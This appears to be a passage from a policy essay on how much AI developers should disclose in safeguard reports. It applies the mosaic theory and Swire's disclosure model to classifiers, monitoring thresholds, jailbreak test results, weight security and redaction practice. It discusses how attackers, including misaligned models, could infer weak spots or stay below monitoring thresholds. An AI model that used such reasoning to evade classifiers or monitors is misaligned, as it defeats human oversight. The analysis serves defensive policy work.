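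But a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Swire concluded that secrecy about surveillance keeps its value even when attacks are frequent and take little effort. AI developers use both kinds of defence. A classifier that blocks a message is like the pit, since the user sees the refusal and can try again. A monitor that flags a conversation for staff to read later is more like the camera. Developers therefore have a better reason to keep their monitors secret than their classifiers.

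Swire later separated two effects of disclosure, how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the resulting article, which names four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

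Disclosing a flaw in widely used software is a case of information sharing, because it informs the thousands of organisations that have to install the repair as well as attackers. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can repair a classifier for every user at once without telling anyone. In this respect the developer is more like an army than a software company, and it has less reason to publish its weaknesses.

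Publication can still improve the defence by making the developer accountable. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and a developer has something close to a monopoly on knowledge of its own safeguards. But his model doesn't establish how much openness is enough. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that the model ranks its factors as high or low without numbers, so two honest people could rate the same passage differently.

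Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the security field's experience to AI. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps out people who might find faults. Auguste Kerckhoffs made a similar point in 1883, writing that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands.

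CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton blog post replying to Swire, gives advice about which secrets to rely on. A cryptographic key is a good secret because its owner can easily change it and can calculate how hard it is to guess. A system's design is a poor secret because it lacks both properties. In a safeguard report, the number of flagged messages that triggers a staff review is fairly like a key, since the developer can change it. The general design of the safeguards is not like a key, so the developer should expect attackers to learn it.

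This advice applies imperfectly to AI. Hall and colleagues note that publishing a measure of performance can make it easier to game, which they think has no good parallel in security research. They also mention a suggestion that AI is closer to biosecurity because its weaknesses are hard to fix. A trained classifier will always make some mistakes, so its developer can't remove them all before publishing a report. That is a reason for some secrecy, even in a system designed as Kerckhoffs recommended.

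### Seven kinds of content

Two of the mosaic argument's five premises apply almost equally to every passage in a report on weapons. Some people will certainly look for ways around the safeguards (premise 2), and the damage if they succeed could be enormous (premise 3), though nobody can say how likely that is. The sorting below therefore depends mostly on what a passage reveals when combined with other facts (premise 1), whether withholding it would hinder an attacker (premise 4), and what the public would lose if it were withheld (premise 5).

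| Content | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of protection | No plausible hazard | Users encounter many of the protections anyway |
| Test results as rates | No plausible hazard if overall; hazard only in combination if detailed | A breakdown can show where to start |
| Who tested, and for how long | No plausible hazard | It reveals effort but no technique |
| Monitoring thresholds | Direct hazard if exact | An attacker can stay just below them |
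| Response times | Hazard only in combination | They matter to someone who has found a weakness |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Direct hazard | The description may be all an attacker needs |
| Security of model weights | Direct hazard for gaps; hazard only in combination for a list of controls | A gap shows where to break in |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how much a developer can publish about the first three. The published version, redacted from an internal report on preventing misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes classifiers that block messages, slower and more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. An attacker could discover the blocking by asking a forbidden question, so hiding its existence would not satisfy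 premise 4.

The test results are more informative. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The results show attackers that getting all eight answers is possible but slow, which may deter some of them. They are more useful to the public, because Anthropic added that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and might be less robust.

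A detailed breakdown by subject is riskier. If a classifier stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in nine subjects but only 80 per cent in a tenth, an attacker who reads the breakdown knows which subject to try first. They still need a request that gets through, so the breakdown is hazardous only when combined with one.

Anthropic also reported that in an earlier study 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the questions. Knowing the number of testers and hours doesn't help an attacker find one, but outsiders need those numbers to judge the result, because a failure after 3,000 hours is much stronger evidence than a failure after three. A developer can withhold the testers' names to protect them and still publish the numbers.

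Exact monitoring thresholds are a direct hazard for the same reason as the IRS's audit cutoffs. A general figure for monitoring coverage is less useful to an attacker and more useful to the public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of that report, notes that Anthropic published such figures for internal use of its models. For some kinds of use, the monitors checked well under 1 per cent. Anthropic described specific ways of disabling the monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The concern about training data is unusual because the possible adversary is a future model that has read the report.

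Response times matter most to someone who already has a working jailbreak and wants to know how long it will last. Anthropic said that it could often make quick repairs within one to ten days, while more fundamental ones might take weeks or months. It also said that an amateur would probably need an AI's help over weeks or months to make a weapon. Together, these facts suggest that a quick repair would probably arrive in time, provided Anthropic noticed the jailbreak, but a slow one might not. In this case, combining the facts helps the public judge the protection, which is a reason to publish both.

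The August report listed ten security controls for the model's weights and redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying the six. A thief would learn that most of the controls have some limitation but not which ones, and there are 210 possible sets of six. Other readers would learn that the controls are more limited than the list alone suggests. Publishing the caveats would probably be dangerous by itself, while the list might help someone who also knew a good deal about the company's staff and suppliers.

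The easiest redactions to defend therefore don't need the mosaic argument. In the redaction notice for its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because it would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same phrase. A passage that is dangerous only when combined with other documents would not obviously fit that description.

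### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

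A method for breaking cryptography that people still use is a direct hazard. Swire's two effects explain why the companies could reasonably publish a warning but withhold the method. The warning greatly helps defenders by giving them a reason to adopt the new standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. The method would greatly help attackers but add little for most defenders, who need the same remedy with or without it.

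The timelines are harder to classify, because knowing how long a discovery took doesn't let anyone break code. Someone who also knew what the companies' models could do at the time might work out how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. That would be a mosaic argument, but the companies gave no separate reason for withholding the timelines. Any protection is also likely to be temporary, because if two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third may too.

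In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, noting that neither affected any system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Outsiders can't check the December findings that way. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the statement appeared. Fuller disclosure might also have alarmed people, but without the evidence they had no good way to tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one.

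### How separate reports could add up

Suppose a developer tests its classifier on ten subjects, with the same number of requests in each, and reports that it blocked 97 per cent overall. Six months later, the developer leaves out one subject and reports 99 per cent for the other nine. If the classifier and the tests haven't changed, anyone can work out the missing rate. The ten rates add up to 970 and the nine add up to 891, so the rate for the omitted subject is 79 per cent. This is a genuine mosaic, because readers can combine the two reports to find the classifier's weakest result, which neither report states. Anthropic's regular risk reports will give readers many chances to make such comparisons.

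The problem may also extend across companies. One developer might explain how it trains its classifiers while another reports what mistakes such classifiers make. If a third developer uses the same design, an attacker can learn about its weaknesses from the other two companies' reports. Each company may have reviewed its own report carefully, as the two offices did with the navy's cards. But the third developer can't solve this by redacting its own report if the other two are already public. Similar designs make the facts more likely to reveal something together (premise 1), but they also make one company's redaction less effective (premise 4). Swire suggested that software makers vary their products so that one attack wouldn't work on every copy, and AI developers could vary their classifiers for the same reason.

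Language models make aggregation easier because they can read every published report and compare the numbers in minutes. A model trained on public web pages may also have the reports in its training data, even if no one decided to collect them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details of safeguards could help misaligned models as well as human adversaries. They also report that government testers with access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers found weaknesses, and that the companies used these findings to improve the classifiers.

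Defenders of redaction can add that a report lets attackers learn about safeguards without being seen. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, a post to a security mailing list, quotes Swire's reply to the objection that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary. Swire said this isn't always possible when the program runs on somebody else's system. Most users of the leading models run them on somebody else's system, and each attempted attack gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker.

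Suppose an attacker needs 50 hours of trial and error, and in each hour the developer has a 5 per cent chance of catching them and closing the account. Their chance of finishing is about 8 per cent. If a passage in a report saves them ten hours, it rises to about 13 per cent. That increase of five percentage points could matter a great deal if success meant a biological weapon. The increase would be much smaller if the attacker could open another account and carry on.

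### What attackers can learn without the report

An attacker with an account can learn about the filters by testing them. The four people who beat all eight questions in Anthropic's challenge did so through repeated attempts, though the organisers gave them feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get. A developer that withholds a fact about its filters should therefore estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to discover it. If three would be enough, the redaction protects very little. This argument is weaker for monitors and weight security, which a user can't easily test.

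Details also become obsolete. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its most advanced agents, which put the August report's coverage figures out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. The calculation that revealed the 79 per cent fails as soon as the developer retrains the classifier. Old reports keep some value because general designs last longer than numbers, but an attacker can't simply add the reports together.

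A developer's mosaic claim can also be as hard for outsiders to check as a government agency's. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) criticised governments for treating the possibility of helping terrorists as a sufficient reason for secrecy. An AI developer that writes only "public safety" beside a redaction asks readers to accept the same insufficient reason.

Outside scrutiny can also improve the safeguards. METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But Rein needed access to the company's systems, so this is better evidence for giving outside experts access than for publishing everything they see.

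Hall and colleagues describe a case that supports both sides. Companies and governments once published supposedly anonymous data about people's internet searches, film viewing and other activities. Researchers showed they could identify some of the people, often by combining the data with other records. That confirmed the danger of releasing facts that look harmless, and nobody could take the data back. But people had voiced doubts about anonymisation for years before researchers persuaded organisations to be more careful by publishing these attacks.

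### A report with ten items

Suppose a developer proposes to redact the ten passages below from its safeguard report because an attacker could combine them. The developer and its numbers are invented. The table gives a decision for each passage based on whether it is dangerous alone, what it would add to other facts, and what the public would lose if it were redacted.

| Passage | Decision | Reason |
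|---|---|---|
| 1. A classifier reads every message and can block it | Publish | Any user can discover this |
| 2. Testers got through in 6 of 400 attempts | Publish | It shows how well the classifier works, but not how to beat it |
| 3. Forty outside testers spent 2,000 hours | Publish | Readers need it to interpret the result |
| 4. Staff review an account after 12 flagged messages in a week | Withhold the number | Direct hazard |
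| 5. Most repairs take three to nine days | Publish | It adds little unless an attacker has a jailbreak, and the public needs it |
| 6. One kind of disguised request still gets through | Withhold the description until repaired | Direct hazard |
| 7. The blocking rate in each of 12 subjects | Publish the overall and lowest rates without naming the weakest subject | The full list shows where to start |
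| 8. Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Publish | The rule works even if a thief knows about it |
| 9. One data centre does not yet enforce that rule | Withhold the location until repaired | Direct hazard |
| 10. The name of the company that supplies the monitoring software | Withhold if it is not already public | Hazard only in combination |

The developer can publish five passages unchanged and the seventh in less detail. Four redactions remain, and three of them protect information that would be dangerous on its own. The developer can still tell readers something in each of these three cases. For the sixth passage, for example, it could say that one known weakness remains, which it expects to fix by June. An attacker gains little from this, since anyone attacking a classifier already assumes it has weaknesses.

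The developer needs to check the seventh passage against earlier reports. Suppose last year's report gave the rates for 11 of the 12 subjects, and neither the classifier nor the tests has changed. Readers could then calculate the twelfth rate from the new overall rate, just as they could calculate the 79 per cent from the two averages. The developer would have to round the overall rate or withhold it until after retraining the classifier.

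Only the tenth redaction, the supplier's name, depends entirely on the mosaic argument. The name is harmless by itself, but an attacker could combine it with public notices about flaws in that company's software. Suppose there are five equally likely suppliers, the attacker has time to prepare for only one, and at any moment there is a 2 per cent chance that the monitoring software has a usable flaw the developer hasn't repaired. Knowing the name would then raise the attacker's chance of preparing for the right supplier and finding such a flaw from 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent.

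The supplier's name doesn't show how well the monitoring works, so the public loses very little from the redaction, and an increase of 1.6 percentage points is a reasonable ground for withholding the name. If the supplier's website lists the developer as a customer, the increase is zero and the developer should remove the redaction. The reason also stops applying when the developer changes supplier. This claim is specific enough to disprove, unlike the developer's original claim about all ten passages.

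A developer could also score each passage. *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, which Johnston wrote at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed an index to help people decide how much to disclose about a weakness and in what forum. Scores would make a developer's decisions easier to compare, though somebody would still have to check that the developer hadn't chosen them to fit the answer it wanted. Considering the forum is also useful, because a passage that is too dangerous to print may be safe to show to a few people.

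### Alternatives to redaction

Developers can use several of these measures together, and most of them still involve withholding something from the public.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for an independent reviewer | Sensitive details, while an outsider checks them | Readers must trust the reviewer, and another person could leak the details |
| Delayed publication | Weaknesses until the developer repairs them | The public may learn too late to object |
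| Coarser numbers | Exact thresholds and weak spots | A broad range can conceal a large difference |
| Withholding one key item | The dangerous conclusion, while the rest stays public | It fails if an attacker can get the item elsewhere |
| A public log of redactions | Readers' ability to see what is missing and why | An entry can itself give a clue |

An independent reviewer can check a mosaic claim without making the combination public, by reading the withheld passage alongside earlier reports to see whether they reveal anything together. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026)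 proposes limiting high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security and redacting only sensitive information that isn't central to the results.

A reviewer who works for several developers could spot combinations that no single company can see. But the reviewer's files would be a compilation of every company's weaknesses, and a very attractive target. Brundage and colleagues focus more on the danger that reviewers will be too friendly. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. For the most advanced companies, they propose a near-term goal of reaching the second of their four levels of assurance, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's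 statements.

Contracts also determine what the reviewer may tell the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluator would keep editorial control, while the developer would have limited time to point out factual errors and a narrowly defined right to redact. The paper acknowledges that detailed reports take more work than summaries and carry a greater risk of exposing vulnerabilities. Access also helps only if someone uses it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

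Delaying publication makes sense for the sixth and ninth passages in the invented report, because they stop being dangerous once the repair is done. Security researchers already tend to tell a system's owner about a flaw before telling the public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software vulnerabilities left the total volume of attacks unchanged but made attacks happen earlier. Waiting for a repair keeps attackers from getting that earlier start. A developer could keep a weakness secret forever by never finishing the repair, so it should also set a date by which an outsider will review the delay. Even a short delay may mean that the public learns about a serious weakness only after the developer has replaced the model.

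Coarser numbers work well for response times, since the public learns nearly as much from "usually within two weeks" as from "three to nine days". They work badly for rare failures, because a classifier reported to block between 90 and 99 per cent of dangerous requests could be letting through anything from 10 to 100 in every thousand. A developer can also summarise a passage instead of removing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lets OpenAI summarise or redact its safeguard results.

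A developer can apply the keystone principle to a report by withholding the one item that, combined with the rest, would reveal the sensitive information. In the example with two averages, the developer could publish the first overall rate and withhold the second until it retrained the classifier. To do this, it would have to know which item to withhold and control every other way of getting it. That is realistic for a developer's own test results, but much less realistic for a design that several companies use.

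A public log would list each redaction with its subject, the reason for it, the date the reason expires and the name of anyone outside the company who has read the passage. For a mosaic claim, it would also list the kinds of facts an attacker would combine with the passage. Existing practice covers only part of this. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists an "[Appendix redacted]", which shows that an appendix is missing but not its subject. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every place where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

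The log has to be vague enough not to repeat the mistake of the court papers from which Howard Morland learned about the hydrogen bomb. An entry that reads "Weakness in physical security, until repaired" is probably safe, but one that names the data centre is not. Readers couldn't use the vaguer entry to check whether the weakness was real, but they could check whether the developer published the passage in the next report once the reason for secrecy had expired.
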